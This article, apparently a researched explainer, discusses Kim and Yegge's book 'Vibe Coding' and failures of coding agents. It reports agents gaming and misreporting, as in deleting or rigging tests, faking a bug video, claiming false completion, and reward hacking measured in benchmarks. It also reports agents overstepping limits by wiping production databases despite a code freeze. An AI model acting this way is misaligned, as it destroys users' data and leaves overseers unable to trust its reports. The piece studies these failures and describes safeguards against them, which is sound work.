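# Steve Yegge on the dangers of unsupervised coding agents

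## Steve Yegge, Gene Kim and what they mean by vibe coding

Steve Yegge is an American programmer and blogger who has worked in software for about forty years. Since 2024 he has urged other programmers to let AI write their code. Gene Kim studies how companies build and release software. In *Vibe Coding* (2025), Kim and Yegge explain how to work with coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and run tests by themselves to complete a task. They recommend agents warmly, but they also describe in detail how agents went wrong on their own projects, including cases of lost tests and code.

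Dario Amodei discusses these failures in his foreword. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, the agent in many of the stories. He does not think most such failures could lead to catastrophe while they stay within software development, but he expects them to give "a useful heads-up" about how AI might go wrong in bigger ways. He leaves open whether they come from error or from something like intention on the model's part.

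### The authors

Yegge says he worked at Amazon from 1998 to 2005, at Google from 2005 to 2017, and at Grab, a Southeast Asian ride, delivery and payments company, from 2017 to 2020. At Google he created Grok, a map of all the company's code that engineers used to search and navigate it. Programmers elsewhere know him mostly for his blog and for an internal memo about Amazon and Google that became public by accident in 2011. In 2022 he joined Sourcegraph, which sells tools for searching code, as head of engineering. Yegge writes that he gave up that post in February 2024 because he felt he did not understand AI well enough, and went back to programming on Cody, the company's first AI assistant.

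Most of his stories about agents involve Wyvern, a multiplayer online game he began in 1995 (he has also given the year as 1996). It has had more than 250,000 players and has over four million lines of code and configuration. By 2022 the code had become so hard to change that he stopped developing it. In *Adventures in babysitting coding agents*, a 2025 interview on the podcast Changelog & Friends, Yegge said he tests agents on Wyvern because it is large, old and his own, so he can see when they have done something wrong.

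Kim wrote a security tool as a student at Purdue University in 1992. It became the commercial product Tripwire, and he spent thirteen years as founder and chief technology officer of the company that sold it. He then turned to research on DevOps, an approach in which the people who build software also help run it. He and his colleagues surveyed more than 36,000 people in technical jobs over six years for the *State of DevOps Reports*, asking, among other things, how often their teams released changes and how quickly they recovered from failures. Kim had written almost no production code since 1998. In 2024 he and Yegge spent forty-seven minutes building a tool with a chatbot to cut excerpts out of videos. Kim estimated that writing it by hand would have taken two or three days.

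### The book and its disputed title

IT Revolution, a publisher Kim founded, released Kim and Yegge's 320-page manual for working developers on 21 October 2025. Kim and Yegge propose ways to prevent, detect and correct the failures they describe, grouped by whether the work takes seconds, hours or days. They write as enthusiasts and believe that nobody should still write code by hand unless they have to.

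Their boldest claim is that a programmer can at times become ten times as productive. Much of the support for it comes from Kim's count of his own work. In four days he produced 4,176 lines of code, nearly half of them tests, from 251 written requests. He puts that at sixteen times his historical average. Lines of code measure volume, though, and Kim and Yegge concede in a footnote that vibe coding does not automatically make code better. They write that making it better is the programmer's responsibility.

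The book's title caused an argument before publication. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, coined "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post. He described a way of working in which a programmer gives in to the vibes and can "forget that the code even exists". He accepted all the AI's changes, no longer read them, and pasted error messages back in without comment. In popular use, the term means accepting AI-generated code without reading it.

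Kim and Yegge use "vibe coding" in a different sense, to mean building software by directing an AI that writes the code, while the human oversees the work, criticises the results and stays responsible for checking them. They call this "vibe coding for grown-ups" and include security reviews and thorough testing. They had planned to name the book after Yegge's earlier term, "chat-oriented programming", until Karpathy's phrase caught on.

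The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Two publishers and three authors fail to understand what "vibe coding" means*, objected that the phrase already had a clear meaning, "generating code with AI without caring about the code that is produced". The book's subtitle promises software fit for customers, which Willison did not count as vibe coding. He pointed out that Karpathy's post recommends the method for throwaway weekend projects. Kim and Yegge quote much of the post in their first chapter, but not that sentence. Willison later wrote, in *Beyond Vibe Coding* (2025), that the attack felt "a bit mean".

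Willison was right about the word. The real difference is whether anybody reads the code, and even people who insist on that distinction have found it hard to maintain. Yegge told Changelog & Friends that he was building a new Wyvern client "totally vibe coding style", telling the agent what he wanted and using two programming tools he did not know. A programmer working this way can see whether the game works on screen but would have difficulty judging the code. A year after his attack, Willison reported in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026) that careless and professional use had begun to converge in his own work.

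Kim and Yegge hold programmers responsible for the work they delegate. They compare the programmer to a head chef, who does not chop every vegetable but cannot blame the cooks if a bad dish reaches a customer.

### One session with a coding agent

Programmers can exercise that responsibility only to the extent that they can see what the agent did. With the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, a programmer had to copy each piece of code from the conversation into the project, and so at least handled every piece. Kim and Yegge date the shift to agents that change the files themselves to early 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's work into three phases (gathering context, taking action and verifying results), which blend into one another and repeat.

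Suppose a programmer types a sentence asking a coding agent to add a "like" button to a web page, an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*. The agent has access to the project's repository, the stored files and their recorded history, which programmers usually manage with a tool named Git. The sentence leaves out a good deal, such as whether visitors can take back a like or have to sign in first. The agent may ask about these details or guess. If it guesses, someone has to read the code to find out what it chose.

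Next the agent searches the repository and opens the files that look relevant. The programmer can watch the file names go by, but cannot easily notice when the agent has missed a file it should have opened.

An agent is also limited by its model's context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at one time, including both input and output. In OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Michael Bolin (2026) explains that an agent might take hundreds of actions in a single turn, such as searches and commands, and could exhaust the window. Anthropic's *Best practices* says that the window fills up fast and that the model does worse as it fills. A programmer may be able to see how full the window is, but the screen doesn't show which earlier instructions the model has stopped following.

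The agent then writes its changes straight into the files, and the programmer can call up a "diff", a list of the lines the agent removed and added. The diff may be a page long for a button and thousands of lines long for an afternoon's work. Most of what programmers miss at this stage is in the diff, and they could find it by reading patiently.

In one such case, Kim told an agent to load a file from a particular resources directory and explained how. The agent wrote code that loaded the file in a different way. The program ran correctly from Kim's project folder, but it would have failed once another program tried to use it as a component, perhaps months later. Kim caught the mistake because he inspected the changes.

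Git offers some protection at this stage. A programmer can save a snapshot of the project, called a commit, and return to it later. They can also keep experimental work on a branch, a separate line of commits, and merge it into the main line later. But Git restores only what somebody has committed, so if the agent overwrites edits made since the last commit, Git has no copy of them. The agent can also run Git commands itself, so it may create, merge or delete branches whose names mean little to the programmer. Kim and Yegge write that for over a decade they had used version control as "a glorified save button". With agents, they found themselves merging selected changes across three or more branches, which they had previously seen only specialists do.

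After editing, the agent runs the test suite, a set of small programs that check whether the software still behaves as intended. One test might simulate a click on the new button and check that the count rises from four to five. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, edits the code again and reruns the suite. The programmer sees how many tests passed and failed. But the tests are files in the same repository, and an agent with permission to edit the code can usually edit them too. Even if every test that ran has passed, the tests may have been changed, or nobody may have written one for the case that matters.

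Finally the agent stops and reports. In Anthropic's description of this kind of session, work ends when "Claude judges it has completed the task" or when it needs more information, so the model that did the work also decides when it is finished. Its report is prose that the model writes, just as it wrote the code, and not a log. A programmer who reads only the report has skipped the diff, the tests and the commits, where a mistake would show.

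Yegge gave Changelog & Friends an example of how little of an agent's work a person may see. The command windows in his text editor had become slow to open, and finding the cause by hand would have meant going through thousands of lines of settings. Late one evening he asked an agent to find the cause, fix it, and check that the windows now opened faster. By then he had switched off all the checks that make an agent ask permission before it acts, a practice he does not recommend to others. He fully expected to find the directory wrecked. In the morning he found a report that named the lines at fault, along with a fix for a second error that had bothered him for a long time. He considered the work good, and had only written the request and read the report.

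### What the authors stand to gain

While Yegge was writing the book, he worked for Sourcegraph, which sold a coding agent called Amp. In the same interview he named Amp as one of three agents that "actually work for you". The book's case studies include the travel company Booking.com, whose developers used Sourcegraph's assistant and reported a 30% gain in coding efficiency. Yegge left Sourcegraph in October 2025, the month the book came out. He lists four paid client engagements in early 2026, and since June 2026 he has worked as an adviser and consultant, with some companies paying him in equity. In *The Shape of Things to Come* (2026), he also mentions "occasional six-figure gigs" teaching companies his techniques, while he runs fleets of agents on Wyvern. He also advertises workshops with Kim. Kim earns part of his living from IT Revolution's conferences and books, and Amodei's company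 sells Claude Code.

All of these interests favour making agents look good. A story in which an agent ruins its owner's work makes agents look bad and embarrasses the person who tells it. Several early readers told Kim and Yegge that the accidents looked like rookie mistakes for people with decades of experience. The two replied that they had thought they were being cautious, and compared themselves to lifelong horse riders handed the keys to a racing car. Advocates have little reason to invent such episodes, so it is reasonable to believe the accidents happened more or less as told.

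But Kim and Yegge sell safeguards as well as agents, so readers frightened by the accidents have more reason to finish the manual or book the workshop. In their chapter on failures, they don't say how many sessions went without a problem, so readers can't work out from the stories how often agents do such things. Most of the stories come from two people, one of whom lets his agents act without asking, and involve agents from early 2025. Newer models may fail less often or in other ways.

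Kim and Yegge cite one broader piece of evidence, a 2024 finding from DORA, the Google research group that continues Kim's surveys. Each 25% increase in the adoption of generative AI went with 7% worse stability, meaning more outages and longer recoveries, and a 1.5% slowdown in delivery. Kim and Yegge call this the "DORA anomaly" because it conflicts with their own experience, and they have begun a joint research project with the group to investigate it. The finding is a correlation and predates Claude Code, so it may be weak evidence about agents. But Kim and Yegge's good experiences are anecdotes, as are their accidents, and anecdotes are not enough to dismiss the survey or to conclude that agents in general are unsafe.

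## Deleted tests and lost code, and how version control limits the damage

In three of Yegge's stories, a coding agent destroyed something he needed. In a fourth, from his friend Luke Burton, an agent came within a keystroke of doing so. Each accident had a different cause, so a safeguard that would have prevented one might not have prevented the others.

### Four accidents

Within two weeks of first using coding agents, Yegge had one converting the automated tests for Wyvern, his online game. The agent disabled some tests, rigged others to pass, and deleted 80% of the cases in one large suite. It did not ask first or mention the deletions afterwards. Yegge heard about them from a colleague, scores of commits later. That night, as Kim and Yegge tell it, he texted Kim that the agent had cared for his tests "like Godzilla cared for Tokyo".

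Nobody had asked for any tests to be deleted. The cause may have been reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure without doing what the people who chose it wanted. Counting the tests would have exposed the damage even if every remaining test passed, as can happen when a suite shrinks from 500 tests to 100. A programmer can set up a check that rejects any commit that reduces the number of tests until a person approves it.

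Yegge himself gave the order that led to the loss of code for the Wyvern client, the program that players run. His agent had created many branches with cryptic names, and during a clean-up he told it to remove the "unneeded" ones. Some held work that had never reached the main line, including most of the new client. About ten thousand lines of code and thousands of files disappeared, the product of several weeks and about $1,000 in Claude Code fees. Yegge noticed one day that the code was missing from his project folder. The backups were gone too, and the code was also missing from the remote, the copy of the repository hosted on Bitbucket.

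Yegge got the code back by luck, because a terminal window was still open in an orphaned copy of the project, the last copy in existence. Kim and Yegge explain that Unix systems keep a deleted folder only as long as some program is using it, so he would have lost everything if he had left the folder in that terminal. This explanation may be incomplete, because an ordinary delete command removes the files inside a folder before the folder itself.

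In this case the agent did roughly what Yegge had told it to. He had not said what made a branch unneeded, and the agent decided on its own. One Git command lists the branches with work missing from the main line, and he could have prevented the loss by asking for that list before he allowed any deletion.

The third loss was in production, the live systems that a program's users depend on. Willison (2025) quoted a July 2025 post in which Yegge wrote that he liked giving his agents "more and more permissions and freedom" to see how far he could push them. He had given one access to his production systems on Google Cloud, and it "promptly wiped a production database password and locked my network". In the quoted passage, Yegge does not say what task he had set or how he discovered the damage. The agent may have misunderstood him or made a mistake, but it could do this damage only because its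 login let it change live systems. A read-only login would have prevented it.

Burton spent two decades at Apple and now works at the chipmaker Nvidia. His hobby is CNC machines, which carve metal parts under computer control. He asked an agent to build a tool for uploading a machine's firmware, its built-in software. The agent proposed a command that would have erased the machine's storage, and Burton was about to press Enter when he saw what it was. "It all scrolled by so fast, I almost missed it," he texted. He would have had to reach the rear panel of the 100-pound machine to repair the damage.

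The agent had asked for permission. But Burton put the tool together in two hours while doing other things, and he was approving commands faster than he could read them. This appears to be common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to promote an automatic replacement for the prompts, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake, so real users may be somewhat more careful. Still, someone who has already approved fifty prompts is a weak safeguard. Burton had already noticed that people usually test this firmware on the machine itself. He would have been safer with a way to test it on his laptop, or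 with a rule that blocked erase commands.

### Uncommitted and unmerged work

Kim and Yegge write that the deleted branches held "uncommitted code that unexpectedly hadn't been merged to main". The chance of recovering the code depends on whether it was uncommitted or only unmerged. Git has a full copy of unmerged work, which is already in commits on a branch, but uncommitted work exists only as edited files in the project folder.

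The story makes more sense if most of the client was committed but unmerged. Deleting a branch does not remove uncommitted edits, because they belong to the folder and not to any branch. Git also sends only commits to a remote, so if the client was once on Bitbucket, as Yegge's account implies, somebody must have committed it.

A Git branch is a name that points to its latest commit, and each commit points back to the one before. Deleting the branch removes the name but leaves the commits in place, at least for a while. Git's ordinary delete command usually won't remove a branch with unmerged commits, but a forced version will, and an agent can run either.

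Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* gives an example with five commits. A programmer resets the project to the third commit, and the last two disappear from the visible history. The command `git reflog` lists the commits the programmer has had open, including the newest lost one, ab1afef. The programmer then runs `git branch recover-branch ab1afef`, which creates a branch at that commit. This brings back both lost commits, because the newer one links to the one before it.

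If the log is missing, `git fsck --full` searches the whole repository store and lists "dangling" commits, which nothing else points to. It shows only their identifiers, so someone has to open the commits to find the right one.

In *Some things are never truly lost*, Saidi (2026) used the reflog to recover two weeks of work from a deleted branch. Saidi had asked Claude whether it had an old copy of the code. Claude searched the Git history instead and found hundreds of old commits, including the last one before what Saidi calls a "disastrous reset". A single command restored the branch.

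Neither command can recover edits that Git never stored. A Packt textbook points out that `git reset --hard` discards all current changes, whether or not the user meant to discard them. It advises saving any current work before trying to recover lost commits, because a careless recovery attempt can destroy more work.

Recovery also has a time limit. By default, Git keeps a reflog entry for 90 days, or for 30 if its commit is no longer part of the branch's current history (Hamano, *git reflog*). Git also runs periodic garbage collection, which removes old commits that nothing points to. The command `git prune --expire now` removes them at once, and an agent told to tidy a repository could well run it. *Vibe Coding Failure Patterns and Solutions* (Kim and Yegge, 2025), a short field guide to go with the book, therefore tells readers to stop all agents and Git operations as soon as work goes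 missing, and only then to try the reflog and `git fsck`.

The reflog also exists only on the machine used for the work, in a hidden folder inside the project. If an agent deletes the whole project folder, it deletes the reflog too, and a fresh copy from the remote will not include it. This may have happened to Yegge. If the hidden folder had survived, one of the two commands would probably have found any committed client code. Kim and Yegge mention neither command in their account, so it is unclear whether the code was beyond recovery or Yegge simply found the open terminal first.

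### Commits, remotes and late discovery

The easiest protection is to commit often. A programmer who commits every ten minutes risks losing at most ten minutes of work. Pushing those commits to a remote puts a copy on another machine, where a bad command on the laptop cannot reach it.

But an agent that can push to a remote can usually delete branches there too, which is probably how the client disappeared from Bitbucket. Hosting services let a repository's owner prevent chosen branches from being deleted, whatever the agent tries. A backup under a login the agent doesn't have gives similar protection. In the field guide, Kim and Yegge also recommend checking regularly that backups work.

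They add that an agent should never delete a branch without manual approval. But Yegge had more or less given his approval when he ordered the clean-up. A request for approval needs to show which commits would be lost, because a person can't judge from a cryptic branch name alone.

All of this works best when someone notices the loss quickly. Suppose an agent deletes tests in commit 100, and a colleague notices at commit 170. Resetting the project to commit 99 would restore the tests but throw away seventy commits of useful work. Yegge faced this choice with the Wyvern tests, because he had made many good changes on the same branch since the deletion.

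The programmer can instead copy the old test files forward. Kim and Yegge describe asking an AI to look for test files that had gone missing within a span of a hundred commits. It found them 43 commits back and restored them, along with the build settings that referred to them. Getting the files back is therefore fairly easy, but making them useful again is more work, because they were written for the program as it was at commit 99. Some will now fail because a feature was changed on purpose, and others because a later commit broke something while there was no test to catch it. Someone has to decide which kind each failure is. If the colleague had noticed the deletion at commit 101, undoing it would have taken a minute. This is one reason Kim and Yegge want agents to work on small tasks with frequent checks.

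### Keeping agents away from live systems

Git can restore code, but it does not hold the contents of a live database, and it could not have brought back Burton's firmware or reopened Yegge's network. To protect systems like these, the owner has to limit what the agent can reach. Owners commonly give the agent a copy of the data and a login that works only on that copy. A person, or a separate release process, then makes the changes to the live system.

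Yegge told Changelog & Friends that he switched off his agents' permission checks and ran them without a Docker container, a closed-off environment in which a program can see only the files its owner chooses. He did not recommend working this way. A container would have protected the files on his laptop, but not his Google Cloud systems as long as the agent inside it had the login.

In the same month as Yegge's post, an agent did worse damage to someone else. Jason Lemkin, a venture capital investor, spent about 100 hours building an app with Replit's agent. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reported that the agent deleted a live database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. Lemkin posted what appeared to be screenshots of the agent admitting to the deletion and to "a catastrophic error in judgment".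 According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, the agent also told him that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version. That was false, and a user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July by promising to separate development databases from production databases automatically. He also said that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents and that a fix was coming. The separation is the more important change. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, so it protected the database only as long as the agent obeyed. Once the databases are separate, an agent working on the development side cannot delete customers' data even if it ignores the user's instructions. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, similarly told TechTarget that companies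 should not rely on "AI guardrails alone" and should enforce the controls that professional developers already know.

Replit could make this change only on its own platform. In April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company founded by Jeremy Crane that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single request to the cloud provider, Railway, deleted both the database and its backups, causing a 30-hour outage. A more capable model had not made up for the excessive permissions. The backups failed because the same request could delete them, much as Yegge's remote repository had failed to protect the Wyvern client.

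### Were these rookie mistakes?

It looked to the early readers who complained of rookie mistakes as if Kim and Yegge had forgotten about version control and automated testing. Kim and Yegge say in their defense that they were new to machines this fast. Later in the book, they also blame feedback that came too slowly, and call their old habits "wildly insufficient". They believe that the old principles still apply, but that programmers need to apply them more often when they produce thousands of lines a day instead of a hundred.

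This is a fair defence in the case of the deleted tests. Most programmers have never had a colleague delete most of a test suite without mentioning it, so they have had little reason to count their tests after every change. A careful reading of the diff would have caught the deletion, but agents produce far more to read than a colleague does. Burton read the command in time, which most of Anthropic's testers failed to do.

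Other experienced people have had similar accidents. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when a small setup error on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real. It erased the live site and a database that held years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support staff, and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make and carry out the changes. Experience with older tools evidently does not protect people from such accidents, although Grigorev had skipped the long-standing precaution of having a human check changes before they are made to live systems.

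Unfamiliarity with agents is a weaker defence for the lost client. Checking what is on a branch before deleting it was good practice long before agents existed, even if agents create many more branches to check. Unfamiliarity is no defence for the Google Cloud password, because by his own account Yegge was giving his agents more freedom to see what would happen. In the same post he called running them without permission checks "dangerous and stupid". He gave Changelog & Friends a simpler explanation than the one in the book, saying that he and Kim had both made "terrible mistakes" and that "you get overconfident".

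## False reports of success, reward hacking and how to check an agent's work

A missing database is much easier to notice than work that an agent reported as finished but never did. Chapter 11 of *Vibe Coding* is about agents that cut corners, which Kim and Yegge sort into four kinds.

"Baby-counting" means leaving things out. For example, an agent asked to convert ten web pages might convert eight and not mention the other two. Kim and Yegge call such omissions obvious, and anyone who counts the pages can find them. Counting does not help with a "cardboard muffin", their name for an AI "actively disguising incomplete or fake work as genuine completion". For example, a function that should look up today's exchange rate might always return 1.08.

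"Half-assing" is when an agent writes code that works but is badly made. Kim and Yegge write that models have seen the best ways to write software, yet often produce "tangled, unmaintainable code" when left alone. Agents also leave behind unneeded files, such as temporary scripts and old plans. Kim and Yegge suggest having the agent clean up.

Someone who looks through the files can see tangled code and litter. Omissions and fakes are more dangerous because the agent usually reports that everything is done. Such a report is a false completion, whatever caused it. Kim and Yegge put much of the blame on pressure. They write that an agent "goes into crisis mode" when it has little room left in its context window, faces complex requirements or nears its output limit.

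### Is it reward hacking?

The chapter's title refers to this behaviour, reward hacking, as "hijacking the reward function". Suppose a suite has 100 tests, of which 20 fail, and a programmer asks an agent to raise the pass rate. The agent deletes 80 tests, including the 20 that fail. The remaining 20 all pass, so the pass rate rises from 80% to 100%. The software still has the same faults, and the number of passing tests has dropped from 80 to 20.

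Reward hacking explains only some of these deletions. Removing the 20 failing tests would have produced the same score, so the agent gained nothing by deleting the other 60. It may have found whole files easier to delete than single tests, or mistaken the tests for obsolete ones. Reward hacking may not fully explain why the Wyvern suite lost 80% of its cases either.

The word "reward" is also misleading for an agent at work. During training, a model attempts a task and a program scores the attempt, often by running tests. This score is the reward, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. An agent on Yegge's laptop receives no reward for passing his tests. If reward hacking is the cause, the model must have learned a habit in training that persists after release.

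Training can produce such habits. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superhuman AI, Rogero (2026) quotes notes that OpenAI's models wrote during training, including "We can circumvent verify to always return true." In another experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that when human instructions conflicted with the automatic grader, the model o3 favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training went on. Anthropic found that learning to reward hack also made a model much more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research.

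But other causes can produce the same false report. An agent may forget an instruction as its context window fills, misunderstand what the programmer wanted, or misread a log. The agent's written reasoning sometimes helps to tell these causes apart. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, studied agents that could take shortcuts on tasks with honest solutions. Rogero reports that in 72% of the reward hacking episodes, the model wrote a rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Such a rationale makes a slip unlikely, but the model may still have misunderstood what the user would accept.

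If agents' false reports were simply mistakes, some should be false reports of failure. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest a bias towards good news. Models might learn this bias from test scores or from human raters who prefer to hear that a task went well.

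In his foreword, Amodei calls the failures "misaligned" actions, in quotation marks, and writes that Anthropic's researchers are still working to understand them. He was right to leave open whether the agents mean to deceive, since a trained habit could produce a deceptive report without any plan to deceive.

### Tests that tempt agents to cheat

When an agent passes a test, it can be hard to tell whether it solved the problem or cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tests that no honest solution could pass. In the simplest example, the agent has to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but the test requires the function to reject 7.

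Researchers altered tests from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software projects. The agents could edit the tests and had up to ten attempts. The researchers told them not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the written description.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests contained one wrong expected value, but on only 2.9% of the puzzles with the same kind of error. Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks, such as objects programmed to count as equal to anything. These rates don't measure cheating in ordinary work, because none of the tasks could be passed honestly.

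In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. Most of the problems could be solved without cheating. Each agent worked in a folder that contained the testing script and most of the test cases with their answers. The researchers hid up to ten cases per problem.

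On the 145 clear problems, Codex wrote known answers into its code 0.7% of the time, Claude Code 2.1%, and Gemini CLI never. The other nine problems had faulty tests or tests that rejected valid answers. On those nine, Codex did so four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Claude Code also submitted shortcuts for 20.7% of the clear problems. These worked for only some inputs. Some, for instance, returned 0 for every large input.

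In six cases, Gemini CLI deleted the testing script, similar to what happened to the Wyvern tests, but its solution was correct each time. Gabor and colleagues think the model had learned in training to clean up its own test files and applied the habit to someone else's. So a deleted test is not enough to show that an agent was reward hacking.

### Are newer models better?

Kim and Yegge note that Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released while they were writing, showed a 65% reduction in these behaviours. Zhong and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. But Opus 4.1 still cheated on half of the SWE-bench tasks that contained contradictory tests.

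Telling models not to cheat did not reduce reward hacking in a 2025 test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to figures reproduced by Rogero, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original instructions and still 80% with "Please do not cheat" added. The rate was 95% when the instructions asked models to use only the methods that the task's designer probably intended.

More specific instructions worked better in *ImpossibleBench*. On puzzles with contradictory tests, different wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. The best version told the model to stop and explain any flawed test, which probably helped by giving it an acceptable alternative to passing. But with the same wording, o3 still cheated on 33% of the puzzles. On the harder SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

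The problem has continued with newer models. Rogero's review cites a METR report from early 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts at one set of tasks. In June, the company Cursor had a model examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. The model classified 63% of the successful solutions as having come from finding a known answer. The same month, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated on the same setup.

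These agents were taking tests with answers they could find, which a programmer's own project usually doesn't have. It is also unclear whether cheating is becoming more common as models improve. Rogero found studies in which more capable models cheated more and others in which they cheated less. In their May 2026 revision, Gabor and colleagues saw reward hacking decline among Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that it had moved to harder tasks. One programmer who uses Codex wrote in notes on Kim and Yegge's chapter that the problem was "all but gone" for them by April 2026. That may well be true of one person's projects, but it would be hard to know without checking the agent's reports against its work.

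### False completion in ordinary work

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, made that comparison for twelve models. They asked agents to review sets of files, then checked the logs to see which files the agents had opened. The standard was lenient, because one distinctive line was enough for a file to count as opened.

Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 had the best record, with 47 complete reviews out of 100, but it falsely claimed full coverage in another 39. This behavior is an example of baby-counting. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

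The results also count against "crisis mode" as a full explanation. Each set of files fitted into every model's context window, so agents were skipping files they had room to read. Difficulty still seems to matter. Rogero cites findings by Thaman and METR that models which behave well on standard tasks may start to reward hack on harder ones.

Agents also give false reports to real users. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

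In one conversation, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that this ensured they would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code had discarded every instruction for creating a table because each one began with a comment. In a separate group of cases, users challenged a claim and the agent backed down. Sorting out the problem then took an average of 4.3 more user messages and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time.

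A report needed only one unsupported claim to count towards Yang's 37%, so many of these errors may have been minor. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce (2026), used a stricter standard. It counted a case as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious. Honest mistakes, such as misreading a log, did not count as severe, but inventing a result could. By this standard, agents seriously oversold their work in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

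In one severe case of a cardboard muffin, an agent asked a user sixteen questions through a broken tool and received sixteen empty replies. It then wrote a file of decisions the user had supposedly made and committed it to the repository. The user asked "where the answers actually came from".

Tampering with tests may be less common in ordinary work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a trial of four coding agents over 504 steps. No agent marked a test to be skipped or produced code that passed the agent's version of the tests but failed the original ones. There were still 13 confirmed overclaims.

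### What each check can catch

Kim and Yegge's field guide describes the "Tests are passing" lie. An agent may report that every test passes when the code does not compile, or refer to tests that nobody wrote. They advise programmers to run the tests themselves and never to commit code on the agent's word alone. They also suggest a tool that runs the tests whenever a file is saved.

Running the tests immediately exposes an invented result, but the programmer also has to count the tests to catch deletions, such as the 80 tests removed in the earlier example.

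Kim and Yegge recommend responding to claims of success with "show me the test output" by default. The output should come directly from the command, since an agent can write convincing fake output in its report. Real output may also come from an earlier version of the code. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program worked on both trial cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Testing the delivered version in a fresh copy of the project would guard against this.

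Software can also compare a report with the log of the agent's actions. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this using GPT-6 Astra and a list of common false claims. It scored 93% on a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

An agent can fabricate evidence as well as claims. Dan Luu, a programmer who writes about software testing, gives an example in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026). In 2025 he gave Codex a range of dates and asked it to find the commit that had introduced a user interface bug. Codex named a commit outside the range, then one or two others that were obviously wrong, and finally a plausible one, which it reported it had confirmed with a test.

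Luu asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment. Codex falsely claimed that it lacked permission and offered a recording from an automated browser instead. The video showed the feature working before the commit and failing after it. Luu was suspicious, so he tried both versions by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial environment to fake the bug.

Running Codex's test would not have helped Luu if the test was part of the same fabrication. Trying the software by hand worked because it did not depend on anything Codex had built. Still, in Luu's experience, requiring a video makes false bug reports somewhat less common, and having agents check the video independently reduces them further.

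Kim and Yegge also recommend test-driven development, in which the tests come before the code, and they suggest having AI write the tests. The programmer can read the tests while they are still short, commit them, and watch for later changes to them. But an agent that has misunderstood the request may make the same mistake in the tests and the code. Luu reports that programmers who care about testing rate the tests that models write by default somewhere between worthless and marginally useful.

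Making the tests read-only prevents an agent from editing them, but Zhong and colleagues found that agents could still cheat in other ways. For example, if a test expects a $100 item to cost $90 after a discount, an agent can write code that returns 90 whenever the price is 100. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

Hidden tests can also miss shortcuts, and three of those Claude Code took in *EvilGenie* passed every hidden case. Luu prefers tests that generate so many random inputs that writing in each expected answer is impractical. He finds that models need a lot of guidance to write these tests well, because they miss variations that even a hasty human would include.

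Few programmers have time to do all this for every change. Kim and Yegge match the depth of testing to the risk and to how well the programmer knows the technology. In their scheme, "white-box" testing means examining the code, and "black-box" testing means checking only what the program does with its inputs.

| | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Programmer knows the technology well** | Exhaustive white-box and black-box testing | Light white-box and black-box testing |
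| **Programmer knows it poorly** | Deep black-box testing, human spot checks of the code, and heavy white-box testing by AI | Black-box testing only: the AI writes some tests, and the programmer checks that the results "look right" |

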